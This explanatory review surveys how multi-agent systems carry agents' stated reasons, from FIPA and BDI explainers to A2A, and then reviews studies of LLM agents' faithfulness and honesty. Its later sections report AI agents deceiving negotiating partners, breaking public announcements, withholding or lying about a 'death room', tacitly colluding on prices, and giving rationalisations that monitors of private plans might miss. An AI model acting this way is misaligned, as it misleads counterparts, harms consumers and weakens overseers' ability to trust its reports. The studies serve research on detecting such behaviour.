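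The outsiders in the CHIVE study performed about as well as Opus reading the transcripts, but the outsiders Inkling-Small and Nemotron scored well below GLM-5.3, which had no training on Qwen's behaviour. An outsider trained on thousands of examples should be at least as good as a careful reader, so something probably went wrong with these two models' training or with how they expressed their answers. The gap of more than 0.2 therefore overstates the value of shared parameters. The observer's lead of 0.08 over GLM-5.3 is a more conservative estimate, but it combines the effects of shared parameters and training.

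Neither difference accounts for the results on hints. Li and colleagues found a self-advantage on hints with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, but Karvonen and colleagues found none on their broader questions with the same two models. Karvonen and colleagues guess that the advantage may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues found none for hints with a different pair of models. Their other guess is that the advantage may take more data to appear when the questions are varied, because a model must learn its general habits before private information can improve its predictions. It would learn those habits quickly in a narrow hint test.

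If the second guess is right, a self-advantage should emerge in the CHIVE test with enough training examples. But that doesn't explain why the observer did so well on moral disputes after training on about 45,000 examples of a quite different kind. Qwen3.6-27B is also larger than either model in the CHIVE comparison, and its observer had a role of its own. Because size, role and training data all differed between the experiments, any of them could be responsible.

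## How have multi-agent systems been designed around agents' stated reasons?

When one agent turns down another's request, the agent that asked needs to know why so that it can decide what to do next. Suppose an analyst agent asks a research agent for a supplier's delivery record and is turned down. If the research agent's login has expired, someone can renew it and the analyst agent can ask again. If the research agent lacks permission to see the record, another agent may be able to fetch it. If no record exists, the analyst agent can decide without one.

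Long before agents ran on language models, designers of multi-agent systems gave reasons a fixed place in the messages that agents exchanged. Most of those agents worked from explicit rules, beliefs and goals, so a programmer could have an agent read a reason from a record.

### Messages with a place for a reason

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) was an association of companies and universities that wrote standards to let agents from different developers work together. In its *Communicative Act Library Specification*, FIPA (2002) defined 22 types of message. Four of them contain a reason:

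| Message | When an agent sends it | Reason in FIPA's example |
|---|---|---|
| refuse | It can't carry out the requested action | Too little money in the account |
| failure | It tried the action and didn't complete it | No file with that name |
| reject-proposal | It turns down an offer | The price is too high |
| not-understood | It couldn't interpret a message | An unknown vocabulary |

The standard required agents to implement only the "not-understood" message, so even a minimal agent had to be able to give one kind of reason.

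In FIPA's example of a refusal, agent i has asked agent j to reserve a ticket from London Heathrow to Munich. The content of j's reply has two parts:

(action j (reserve-ticket LHR MUC 27-sept-97))

(insufficient-funds ac12345)

The first part identifies the action and the second gives the reason. Under the standard, i may conclude that j has not reserved the ticket and considers the reservation impossible, and that the shortage of funds is the cause. Agent i can then pay money into the account and repeat the request, or offer to pay from a different account. If j had lacked the necessary privileges, more money would not have helped, and i would have had to find another agent. A "failure" message would have meant that the reservation was possible when j attempted it, so a second attempt might succeed.

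The standard doesn't guarantee a useful reason. In a refusal or a failure message, the reason may be just the constant "true", which is always correct and explains nothing. A reason may also use terms that the receiver doesn't know. FIPA expected cooperative agents to explain themselves constructively, but didn't require it.

There is also a gap between the standard's English descriptions and its logic. FIPA defined each message by what the sender believes and intends. If φ is the stated reason for rejecting an offer, the message informs the receiver that

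¬Intend(offered action) ∧ φ

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and", so the formula means that the sender doesn't want the action done and that φ is true. It doesn't express that φ is the reason the sender doesn't want the action done. FIPA acknowledged this, explaining that it is hard in general to relate cause to effect, but told developers to treat φ as the cause.

A buyer could therefore reject a batch of plums because it prefers another seller, but give "price too high" as its reason. This would satisfy the formula as long as the buyer believed the price was too high. The reason would be true and relevant but unfaithful, and the seller would cut its price without winning the sale.

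FIPA's definitions also assume that the sender believes what it states. In a footnote, the standard sets aside situations in which an agent has a motive for insincerity, such as keeping a secret. Munindar Singh objected in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998) that standards defining messages by the sender's private beliefs are impossible to enforce, because nobody outside an agent can check what it believes.

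### Reasons that reopen a negotiation

In FIPA's plum sale, the reason for the rejection helps the seller choose its next price. In argumentation-based negotiation, agents also answer each other's reasons. Parsons, Sierra and Jennings gave a well-known example in *Agents That Reason and Negotiate by Arguing* (1998). Agent A wants to hang a picture. It has a hammer, a screw and a screwdriver, but no nail. Agent B has a nail but plans to hang a mirror with it. A asks for the nail and B refuses.

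Bargaining over the price of the nail would fail here. Suppose hanging the picture is worth 8 to A and hanging the mirror is worth 10 to B. A will pay at most 8 for the nail, and B won't sell it for less than 10 because it believes it can't hang the mirror without it. If B refuses without giving a reason, A has no cause to suggest anything other than a higher price.

If B explains that it needs the nail for the mirror, A learns what B wants and what B is assuming. A knows that a screw would hold the mirror just as well, so it offers the screw, the screwdriver and a payment of 1 in exchange for the nail. B still hangs its mirror and is better off by 1, while A gets a nail worth 8 to it by giving up 1 and tools it doesn't need.

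Researchers in this field treat an argument as a conclusion together with the premises that support it. B's conclusion is that it should keep the nail. Its premises are that it intends to hang the mirror, that the mirror needs a nail, and that B has only one nail. Another agent can rebut the argument by arguing for the opposite conclusion, or undercut it by arguing against a premise. A's offer undercuts B's argument by challenging the premise that the mirror needs a nail. If B had refused without giving a reason, A would have had no stated premise to argue against.

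This only works if B's reason is faithful. If B had cited the mirror but was really keeping the nail to stop A from hanging its picture, A's offer of a screw would not have changed B's mind. Giving a reason also carries a risk for B, because A now knows how much the mirror matters to B and could use that in later bargaining. B may therefore have a motive to keep quiet or invent a different reason.

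### Answering "why" from beliefs, goals and plans

An agent can argue like this only if it keeps track of its goals and what it takes to be true. The usual design for such agents is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are the outcomes it is meant to bring about, and intentions are the courses of action it has committed to. A programmer writes a library of plans, each with the goal it serves, a condition for using it, and a series of steps. When the agent gets a new goal, it looks for a plan whose condition fits its current beliefs.

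"Why" questions about a BDI agent are fairly easy to answer because its program records each goal, belief and choice of plan. *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build explanations from such records in three steps. The software first logs what the agent does. It then turns the log into a narrative, a list of events in readable sentences. When someone asks about an event, the software lists the earlier events causally linked to it.

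They observe that a programmer and an ordinary user need different answers, so they define narratives at three levels of detail. Their example is a household robot that fetches beer from the fridge, subject to a daily limit set by the Department of Health, and one evening refuses to do so.

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Domain, for the owner | Why did the robot refuse to deliver the beer? | It had found that the request would break the daily limit |
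| Design, for software architects | Why did the agent tell the owner "too much beer"? | It was dealing with the failure of its goal "owner has beer", using the plan for that case |
| Implementation, for programmers | Why did the agent execute this action? | The log shows the request, the available plan and its condition, the choice of that plan, and the message it sent |

The reader can keep asking why, tracing the robot's message to an intention, the intention to a goal, and the goal to the owner's request for a beer. Yan and colleagues also require the levels to agree, so if one event explains another in the architects' narrative, the program events behind the first must help to explain those behind the second. Their prototype produces narratives at the two more technical levels. The owner's level needs information about the household and its rules that isn't in the program.

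The robot's code shows why the lower levels are useful. When the robot refuses, it sends the owner a sentence that a programmer wrote in advance, stating that it may not provide more than 10 beers a day. But the rule in the program applies only when the robot has already served more than 10, so it serves an eleventh beer and refuses the twelfth. Its explanation therefore slightly misstates the rule. The owner's narrative mentions only a daily limit and doesn't reveal the mistake, but a programmer can find it by following the implementation log back to the rule.

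Yan and colleagues deliberately leave "cause" undefined and let whoever sets up a level decide which events count as causes of others. In a short summary of the framework, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) give the rules they used. At the programmers' level, the system explains an event by the nearest goal that belongs to the same intention. At the architects' level, it explains an action by an intention and an intention by a goal. These rules match events by type and don't test what would have happened otherwise. They are still fairly reliable for a BDI agent, because it chooses its plans by checking their conditions. If the owner had drunk less that day, the condition for refusing would have been false and the robot would have fetched the beer. As with the rule-based expert systems of the 1970s, the record doesn't include the reasons behind the agent's rules, such as why the limit is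 10.

The 2026 summary suggests that the framework could also cover agents built on language models. Unlike a BDI log, though, the trace of such an agent doesn't record any conditions that the agent checked before choosing an action.

### Owing an account of a failure

Someone with a question can consult a BDI agent's log, but a working system also needs to ensure that the right agent learns of a problem and acts on it. In an ordinary program, a function that fails passes an error back to the code that called it, which can then handle the error. Independent agents don't call one another this way, so an agent that fails may have no obligation to tell anyone, and others that learn of the failure may have no obligation to act.

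In a series of papers that includes *Robustness Based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations* (2021), Matteo Baldoni, Cristina Baroglio and colleagues design organisations in which agents take on roles under written rules. An agent that accepts responsibility for a goal can also accept a duty to account for what happened to that goal. The rules determine who may ask for the account, what information it must contain, and which agent must respond to it.

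In the supplier case, the rules might make the research agent responsible for obtaining delivery records and require it to report the cause if it can't. They might also make a coordinator agent responsible for dealing with the report. If the research agent reports an expired login, the coordinator renews the login. If the research agent reports that the supplier keeps no records, the coordinator tells the analyst agent to go ahead without them. FIPA's "failure" message could have carried the same information, but FIPA allowed "true" as a reason and didn't make any agent responsible for fixing the problem.

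Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues focus more on recovering from failures than on assigning blame, but the same rules also make blame easier to assign because they establish who promised what. If the coordinator receives the report and ignores it, the research agent is no longer at fault. The rules can oblige an agent to provide an account with the right contents, but they can't ensure that the account is true, so a research agent that never tried to log in could still report that the login failed.

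### When several components made the decision

One agent's account may be accurate but explain little if the decision depended on several agents. *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* (Winikoff, 2024) describes an imaginary accident in which a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. When an investigator asks why it didn't stop, the system answers that there was a car close behind and that it couldn't perform another manoeuvre. The investigator asks why it couldn't, and further questions reveal that the image-processing module had not recognised the pedestrian, who was carrying packages, as a human being. The system had therefore given priority to avoiding the cars around it.

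One of the car's three components handles the sensors and controls, another applies rules for common situations such as changing lanes, and the third plans for unusual situations by weighing possible harms. In a case like this, the first might detect an obstacle, rule out braking because of the car behind, and hand over to the second. The second might rule out a lane change and hand over to the third, which might select slowing down and hitting the obstacle as the least bad option. The third component puts the safety of pedestrians first, but it can't apply that principle to a pedestrian that the sensors have reported as an object.

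Winikoff proposes giving each component its own "black box", which records the relevant details as the system runs, and its own explainer agent, which answers questions about that component. The explainers are separate because components such as an image classifier and a set of rules need different methods of explanation. An investigator deals only with an interface agent, which passes each question to the right explainer. Answers must come in parts that the investigator can question separately, and must include references to other components, so that a question about why the planner registered an object goes to the explainer for the sensors.

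Winikoff lists several hard problems that the proposal leaves open. The interface must send each question to the right component. Labelling every action with the component that chose it works for simple decisions, but not for one that passed through all three. "Why didn't you swerve?" is harder to answer than "why did you brake?" because the black boxes may not have recorded the options that the system rejected, and recording everything would take a great deal of storage. Investigators also need some way to verify that an explanation is honest, which requires at least a tamper-proof black box. Winikoff suggests using separate hardware or encryption. Even if nobody has altered the record, the explainer could still misinterpret it.

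### Cicero: messages written from planned moves

All these designs depend on records that people can read. Language models let agents negotiate in ordinary English, but they don't keep such records. Cicero, an agent that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, is the best-known attempt to combine negotiation in English with readable records. In Diplomacy, seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Promises aren't binding, so success depends on persuading others to cooperate and judging whom to believe.

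Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues described the system in *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy...* (2022). It writes a message in four steps:

1. It predicts what every player is likely to do, based on the board and the conversations so far.
2. A planning program uses the predictions to choose a move for Cicero and a plausible move that it would like the recipient to make. The researchers call this pair of moves the intent.
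3. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes a message that fits the intent.
4. Filters discard messages that make no sense, don't match the intent or would weaken Cicero's position.

The language model had learned from messages in tens of thousands of human games. The researchers had used another model to label those messages with the moves they seemed to reflect. If z is the intent, Cicero draws its message from

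p(message | board, conversation, z)

A different plan therefore tends to produce a different message. This makes Cicero's statements about its next move more trustworthy than those of a language model without a planner, because Cicero plans the move before it writes the message. However, the intent contains only moves. When Cicero wrote that it would move a fleet because it feared an attack, the plan determined the move, but the language model generated the reason from what it had learned about the reasons human players usually give.

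Cicero played 40 games in an online league against people who didn't know it was a computer program. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. The researchers chose to base its messages on the moves it planned to make, giving up some chances to deceive, and they described it as largely honest. But it kept revising its plans, so it could promise a move it planned at the time and later make a different one.

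Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this description in *AI Deception* (2024), after reading messages from Cicero's games. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on a plan to attack England, then assured England that it would help defend the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that the attack could go ahead. A change of plan doesn't explain this, because Cicero had agreed to the attack before it reassured England. The intent constrains what Cicero writes about its next move much more tightly than what it promises for later turns, which may be how it came to make such promises.

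Two of their other examples involve explanations. After Cicero broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia, the Russian player asked why, and Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to attack first. This may have been true, since the planner predicts other players' moves. But the language model didn't receive the planner's grounds for the move, so it would probably have given the same excuse even if the planner had made no such prediction. Another time, Cicero was offline for ten minutes because of a technical fault. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The designers had no plan or record linked to that kind of question, and the language model gave the sort of answer a human player might give.

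Neither episode shows that Cicero won through deceit. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran two dozen further games between people and Cicero for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They found that Cicero consistently outplayed humans through its tactics but was limited at both deception and persuasion.

### Agent2Agent and the choice of opacity

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) takes nearly the opposite approach to FIPA. It is an open standard that lets agents from different companies find one another, delegate tasks and return results. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0* that more than 150 organisations support the protocol and that version 1.0 became final in March 2026. Actual use may be narrower, since Rijo (2026) reports in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it.

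Under "Opaque Execution", a guiding principle of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents work together using the abilities they declare and the information they exchange, without having to share their thoughts, their plans or the workings of their tools. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* lists privacy and the protection of intellectual property as benefits. A company can sell an agent's services without revealing how the agent works or what data it holds. Opacity also makes the standard easier to adopt, because agents built in different ways have no common format for plans or beliefs. It also avoids Singh's objection to FIPA, since compliance doesn't depend on what an agent privately believes.

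The engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, had practical reasons of this kind. Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes their assistant, which passes questions to about twenty specialist agents within one service and, through A2A, to others outside it. One outside agent holds credentials that the assistant shouldn't have. Customers may also connect their own agents, whose code Eon will never see.

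An agent that delegates a task, which the protocol calls the client, can still ask for quite a lot. It can read the other agent's card, a public file that lists its skills. It can request the current state of the task, the messages exchanged so far and any results, though the other agent may limit how many past messages it returns. It can ask for updates as the work proceeds, and it can try to cancel. The state is one of a fixed list, which makes a comparison with FIPA possible:

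| Situation | FIPA (2002) | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent won't do the task | "refuse", with a field for the reason | State "rejected", with an optional message |
| The agent tried and failed | "failure", with a field for the reason | State "failed", with an optional message |
| The agent needs something from the client | No separate message type | State "input required" or "authorisation required" |
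| The request breaks the protocol | "not-understood", with a field for the reason | A named error, such as "content type not supported" |

A2A is more precise than FIPA about problems a client can fix mechanically. For example, a client that learns the other agent is waiting for authorisation can supply it, and a client that learns it sent the wrong type of file can send another. When an agent rejects a task or fails at it, any reason it gives is free text. Most agents in 2002 could not read free text, but a client built on a language model can, so the lack of a formal vocabulary matters less than it did then. Agents also don't have to give a reason at all, which matters as much as before.

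Agents are opaque by default but may reveal more if they choose. Stephens, Bu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A2A Extensions* that developers can add functions to the protocol and that clients can set additional requirements for the agents they work with. A group of companies could use an extension to require a reason with every rejection, much as FIPA did. Eon's engineers wrote an extension for a related purpose. They found that an answer such as "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week" was weak if a colleague who received it couldn't check it, and that A2A didn't carry enough information about where answers came from. Their extension sends details of the underlying data along with the text, which gives the reader a justification to check. It doesn't explain why the agent chose that data, but few people asking about last week's figures would need to know.

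A2A returns an error if a client sends a message to a task that has ended, whether in success, failure, rejection or cancellation. A client that needs to find out why a task failed therefore has to open a new task, which it can link to the old one with a shared identifier, and ask there. If the other agent runs on a language model, its reply will be a self-explanation written after the event. The client can't check that reply against a plan, a belief or a log of tool calls, because the protocol doesn't require the other agent to reveal them. It can still resend the original request with one detail changed and see whether the result is different, as the purchasing manager did with the supplier notes, if the other company accepts the extra requests.

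## Do agents explain themselves truthfully when they interact?

Suppose the purchasing company has settled on a supplier, and its buying agent is negotiating with the supplier's sales agent. The buying agent turns down an offer of $50 a unit and explains that its budget is too small, but the sales agent can't see the budget. The buying agent may have plenty of money and be refusing because it expects the sales agent to come down to $45, which it won't want to admit because doing so would cost its company money.

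The buying agent's explanation is harder to check than one from a single model answering an exam question. The cause of its behavior may be a belief about another agent, each agent has information the other lacks, and rerunning the conversation with one detail changed may alter everything that follows. The agent could also give a false account of its reasons, either because it doesn't know them or because it gains by misstating them. Researchers try to tell these apart by asking the agent for a private account that the other agents never see, then comparing it with the agent's public messages and actions. The private account is still a self-explanation, so it needs testing too.

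### Reasons stated before a bet

In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected private accounts from language models playing Texas hold 'em, a form of poker. Each player holds two private cards, and shared cards appear in three stages (the flop, the turn and the river), with betting before the first stage and after each one. Six models, including GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, played against one another and against five simple programs, each with a fixed style such as cautious or reckless.

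Before each action, the model wrote a sentence or two of reasoning and filled in a form. It had to rate its hand as weak, medium or strong, state its attitude to risk and its goal, and name any opponent whose habits had influenced it. It also kept a profile of every opponent, with scores from 0 to 1 for five traits, including aggressiveness and bluffing frequency. It updated the profiles after each hand and read them before its next decision.

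Two kinds of auditor then checked the explanations. A fixed set of rules penalised an explanation for contradicting the action or the state of the game, or for leaving out a required claim. A language model also read the full record and judged whether the explanation was faithful or a rationalisation. Most explanations passed before any shared cards appeared, but many more failed afterwards:

| Stage | Decisions | Rationalised, according to the rules | Rationalised, according to the model auditor |
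|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shared cards | 1,533 | 15% | 31% |
| Flop | 411 | 27% | 61% |
| Turn | 291 | 33% | 64% |
| River | 192 | 39% | 65% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as the situation becomes more complex. Larger bets account for part of the increase in decisions classed as rationalised. The rules classed all 278 high-risk actions this way, and such actions made up 9% of decisions before the shared cards were dealt and 17% on the river, the final betting round. But among the remaining decisions, the share classed as rationalised still rose from about 7% to about 27%.

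The larger problem is that an explanation counts as "faithful" here if it is consistent with the action and the state of the game. This is a weaker standard than changing the stated reason and checking whether the action changes. A model that raises with a strong hand and cites the strong hand will pass, even if it raised because it thought its opponent was timid and would have done so with any cards. The audit also penalises mistakes. If a model mistakes a weak hand for a strong one, says the hand is strong and bets accordingly, the auditor's instructions cap its score for hand strength at 2 out of 5. Hands are harder to judge once shared cards are on the table, so some of the extra "rationalisations" may be honest errors.

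Wang and colleagues also compared six model auditors with a second rule-based check and found only moderate correlations, from 0.29 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.39 for Grok 3 mini. This check covered only the action, using criteria such as whether the possible winnings justified the cost of staying in. A player can explain a bad bet accurately, so an auditor could disagree with the check and still be right about the explanation. The correlation was 0.78 with the rules used in the table above, which do cover the explanation. But the auditors were told to penalise some of the same faults as those rules, such as calling a very large raise conservative, which accounts for some of the agreement. Neither result shows that the auditors can recognise the real reason for a bet.

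### Whether the opponent profiles mattered

Wang and colleagues did intervene on one possible cause of the models' play, the opponent profiles. They moved a trait score p up or down to p′ according to

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = log(p / (1 − p)) ± 2.5

For example, an opponent's aggressiveness would change from 0.5 to 0.92 or 0.08, while the rest of the prompt stayed the same. The model's action differed from its original one in about 26% of decisions, and Wang and colleagues report that 88% to 89% of the results were consistent with the expected direction.

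However, when Wang and colleagues reran decisions without changing the aggressiveness score, an average of 24.6% of actions differed from the original, compared with 25.3% when they changed it. They argue that the profiles still mattered because the changes they saw had a preferred direction, and random variation has none. But they give no direction score for the unchanged reruns, and their totals for each action cast doubt on the argument. Making opponents look more aggressive reduced DeepSeek-V3.2's folding by 5.0 percentage points, and making them look less aggressive reduced it by 4.8. Qwen3-32B raised about 4 points more often in both cases. If opposite changes to a belief have nearly the same effect, the cause is probably something about the rerun and not the belief. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the profiles guided play.

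A written profile may also leave out much of what a model has inferred about its opponents. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple statistical models, called probes, to read a language model's activations for hidden facts about a game, such as an opponent's secret card or the identity of a disguised player. In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the language model's own answers to the same question. The probes were trained on examples with the correct answers, so their accuracy shows that the information was available but not that the model used it. Sobotka and colleagues also found that the beliefs encoded in the activations influenced the model's actions less than beliefs written into its prompt.

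### From reasons to decision, and from decision to action

An agent's action may not match its reasoning, either because the agent fails to do what it decided or because its decision does not follow from its reasons. Wang (2026) separated these two failures in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, again using Texas hold 'em.

Agents nearly always did what they had decided. When they had to state the decision on its own line, their action contradicted it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When software instead inferred the decision from phrases in the reasoning such as "should raise", the apparent contradiction rate was 26% for Haiku and 22% for Gemini, because agents mention several actions while weighing their options and the software often picked the wrong one. Studies that extract decisions this way can make agents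 look much less faithful than they are.

Haiku's decisions followed less reliably from its reasons. It had to write down its chance of winning, the pot odds (the chance of winning needed to justify paying to stay in), the rule it was applying, and its decision. In 218 of 1,928 decisions, it gave plausible numbers and the right rule, then broke the rule. In one case, it put its chance of winning at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%. Its rule was to raise whenever its chance of winning exceeded the pot odds by more than 5 points, but it only matched the bet, writing that its hand was marginal.

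All but one of the 218 choices were more cautious than the rule required. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats cut the rate of such choices from 13.9% to 6.8%. Anyone who took the stated rule as the reason for these choices would have predicted the wrong action. The remark about marginal strength may have been closer to the real cause. This kind of lapse made up a third of Haiku's classifiable errors but only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's.

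Agents' actions can also contradict their stated reasons in bargaining. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a study of agents trading with one another, describes 13 acceptances that didn't fit the agent's interests or its reasoning. In 11 of them, the agent recommended rejecting the offer in its written explanation but accepted it, and in the other two it wrongly described the offer as profitable.

### Rewriting a price-setting agent's notes

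None of these comparisons shows what would have happened if the agent had written down a different reason. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested this with agents that set prices. The details below follow their August 2026 revision.

Two GPT-4 agents each set the price of one firm's product for 300 periods. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they could communicate only through their prices. Because the model has no memory between periods, each agent kept two files to read in later periods, one for plans and one for insights. The agents soon settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Prices were higher when the instructions stressed only long-run profit than when they also mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

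Some of the plans gave a reason for keeping prices up. Of 88,419 sentences in the plans files, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To find out whether such a sentence affected prices, Fish and colleagues used a method they call implantation:

1. They returned a finished run to the start of an early period, between the 2nd and the 13th.
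2. They replaced one agent's whole plans file with a single sentence, such as advice to avoid drastic price drops that could start a price war.
3. They erased its insights file, in case it contradicted the new plan.
4. They let the agent set its price and compared this with its price in the same period of the original run.

Three sentences, 42 runs, two agents and 12 periods gave 3,024 comparisons. Each unit costs 1 to produce, and prices rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge. Fish and colleagues then repeated the procedure with four sentences that recommended undercutting the competitor, and prices fell by 0.038.

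An agent that loses all its notes might change its price whatever the new sentence says, and Fish and colleagues acknowledge that they changed several things at once. The second experiment largely answers this concern because both sets of agents lost their old plans and insights, so the loss can't be why one set raised its prices and the other cut them. The content of the sentence made a difference of about 0.077. This is good evidence that a written reason can be a cause of what an agent does next, which is the standard Roy and colleagues set for causal faithfulness.

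The experiment by Fish and colleagues isn't evidence that the agents' explanations were complete, or that the agents would have explained a price correctly if asked. The researchers changed notes from an earlier period, then let the agent write new reasoning, which they didn't edit, before it chose its price. The reason they implanted was rare, appearing in about one in 400 sentences of the original plans. Agents with the instructions that led to higher prices reacted less to the warning about price wars (0.020, against 0.058 for the others). Fish and colleagues infer that these agents were already inclined to avoid price wars, usually without writing it down. If so, the agents left an important influence on the prices out of their notes.

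A merchant might ask the model about its intentions. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it wouldn't and that price-fixing was illegal and unethical. That may be true of explicit agreements, but the merchant would not have learned from it that the same family of models reached high prices without any agreement. The implantation experiments used GPT-4. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 agents also set prices above the competitive level, but they did not test the influence of notes in that check.

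### When the public message differs from the private one

The pricing agents wrote only for themselves, but an agent whose words reach someone with opposing interests may do better by misleading them. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of bargaining between language models, gives the example of a seller that would accept $1.29 but asks for $1.95, 51% more, and justifies this to the buyer as a "fair price". Training can strengthen this habit. The study reports that when Qwen3-8B was rewarded for its gains from bargaining, it learned deceptive strategies under several training set-ups.

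*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' private intentions with their public statements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of six economic games. In each round, each agent privately wrote what it intended to do and what it would announce, made its announcement, heard the others and then acted. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

All three models broke their announcements often in some games and rarely in others. In groups made up only of copies of itself, Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game where everyone's reward depends on the least effort anyone makes. It broke 62% of them in a game where one player must volunteer to give up some reward or everyone loses. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, the model had already written the deviation in its private plan more than 90% of the time. A monitor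 that could read those plans would have had warning, but much less with GPT-5.2 in the volunteering game, where only 4.5% of the broken announcements were in the plan.

A false announcement didn't always benefit the agent that made it. In one game, five diners split the bill equally, so each is tempted to order an expensive dish that the others help pay for. GPT-5.2 agents broke 97% of their announcements and all ended up ordering the expensive dish, for a payoff of 2.00 each. Llama agents broke 98%, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99. A gap between words and actions therefore doesn't by itself show a selfish motive.

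These plans are also mainly statements of what an agent will do, which are easier to check than statements of why it will do it. Shi and colleagues point out that the private plan is generated text and may not reflect the computation behind the action, so they say only that the deviations were premeditated according to the agent's own account.

Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, went further and left private accounts out of their scoring. In their game, four agents choose among four rooms. Three hold food, which is worth most to an agent that doesn't have to share it, and the fourth is a "death room", where an agent loses a point. One agent is told which room that is, and the others don't know that anyone has been told. The informed agent can get the top score either by keeping this to itself or by warning the others and agreeing on who goes where. Each agent also writes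 "private thoughts", but an agent may know that these are recorded and may deceive without stating its intention. Casey and colleagues therefore classified behaviour from the messages, the room choices and the facts of the game.

The informed agent deceived in 73% of 392 runs, although nobody told the models to deceive. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. These figures use a broad definition of deception that includes staying silent. Grok 4.6 withheld what it knew in 69% of its runs, whereas Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs. When Casey and colleagues told all the agents that one of them knew the answer, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. Whether a model is candid or misleading may therefore depend on what it believes the others know.

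Asking an agent for a private account of its thinking can change how it plays. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) avoids this in the party game Mafia, in which players try to identify hidden enemies. After each public remark, the software copies every surviving agent's conversation and asks the copy questions, such as who it suspects. The game continues from the original, so the questions and answers don't affect it. The drawback is that the private answer can't have caused the agent's next move. A researcher could test such an answer by using the software to restart the game from a saved point with a change.

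Agents' private reasoning can be informative even without such a test. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), researchers varied the number of players, whether the end of the game was known in advance, and whether players could communicate. The paper reports that changes which shifted behaviour also shifted the private reasoning in ways that made strategic sense. When the end was known, agents reasoned about it directly. Adding a third player made their reasoning more inclined to conflict, but they seldom discussed what the third player changed, so their reasons left mostly implicit an influence that the researchers knew about.

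Agents can also admit a deception afterwards. In a bidding experiment in *Evolving Deception* (2026), a Gemini agent admitted that it had understated its budget and said this was necessary to stop the seller from inflating the price. Other agents blamed their instructions or used softer words such as "negotiation skill". The admission is easy to check against the agent's real budget, but checking whether the instructions were to blame would mean rerunning the negotiation without the instruction to win.

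### An outside model that questions a simulator

An investigator doesn't have to ask the agents at all. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, built a system called AXIS in which a language model explains the actions of self-driving cars by running experiments in a simulator. The cars follow planning programs and don't explain themselves. The language model has four commands:

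| Command | What it does |
|---|---|
| remove | Takes a vehicle out of the scene from the start |
| whatif | Makes a vehicle do something different from a chosen moment |
| add | Puts in a new vehicle with a starting point and a destination |
| what | Looks up what a vehicle was doing at a chosen moment |

In one scene, a car cuts in front of another and brakes to turn right, and the second car moves to the left lane. A user asks why the second car changed lanes. The language model removes the first car in a simulator, and the second car stays in its lane. The model then puts the first car back and makes the second keep its lane, and the second car has to slow down. After up to ten rounds of such tests, the model explains that the second car changed lanes to avoid being held up. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 wrongly explained that the first car moved ahead and created space.

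Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenes. Claude 3.5 scored how well each explanation matched an expert's account, from 1 to 5, and rated how satisfying it was. It also used each explanation to predict the car's destination and next action, a form of simulatability test. The table compares each model's explanations without and with the simulator.

| Model | Correctness | Destination predicted | Next action predicted |
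|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

With no explanation, the judge correctly predicted the destination 56% of the time and the next action 53% of the time. Explanations written without the simulator helped little or not at all. AXIS improved correctness for all five models, prediction of the destination for four, and prediction of the next action for only two. The judge's satisfaction rose clearly for DeepSeek-V3 but fell for GPT-4.1 and Llama, partly because the judge marked explanations down for lacking exact times and distances, which a human reader might not miss.

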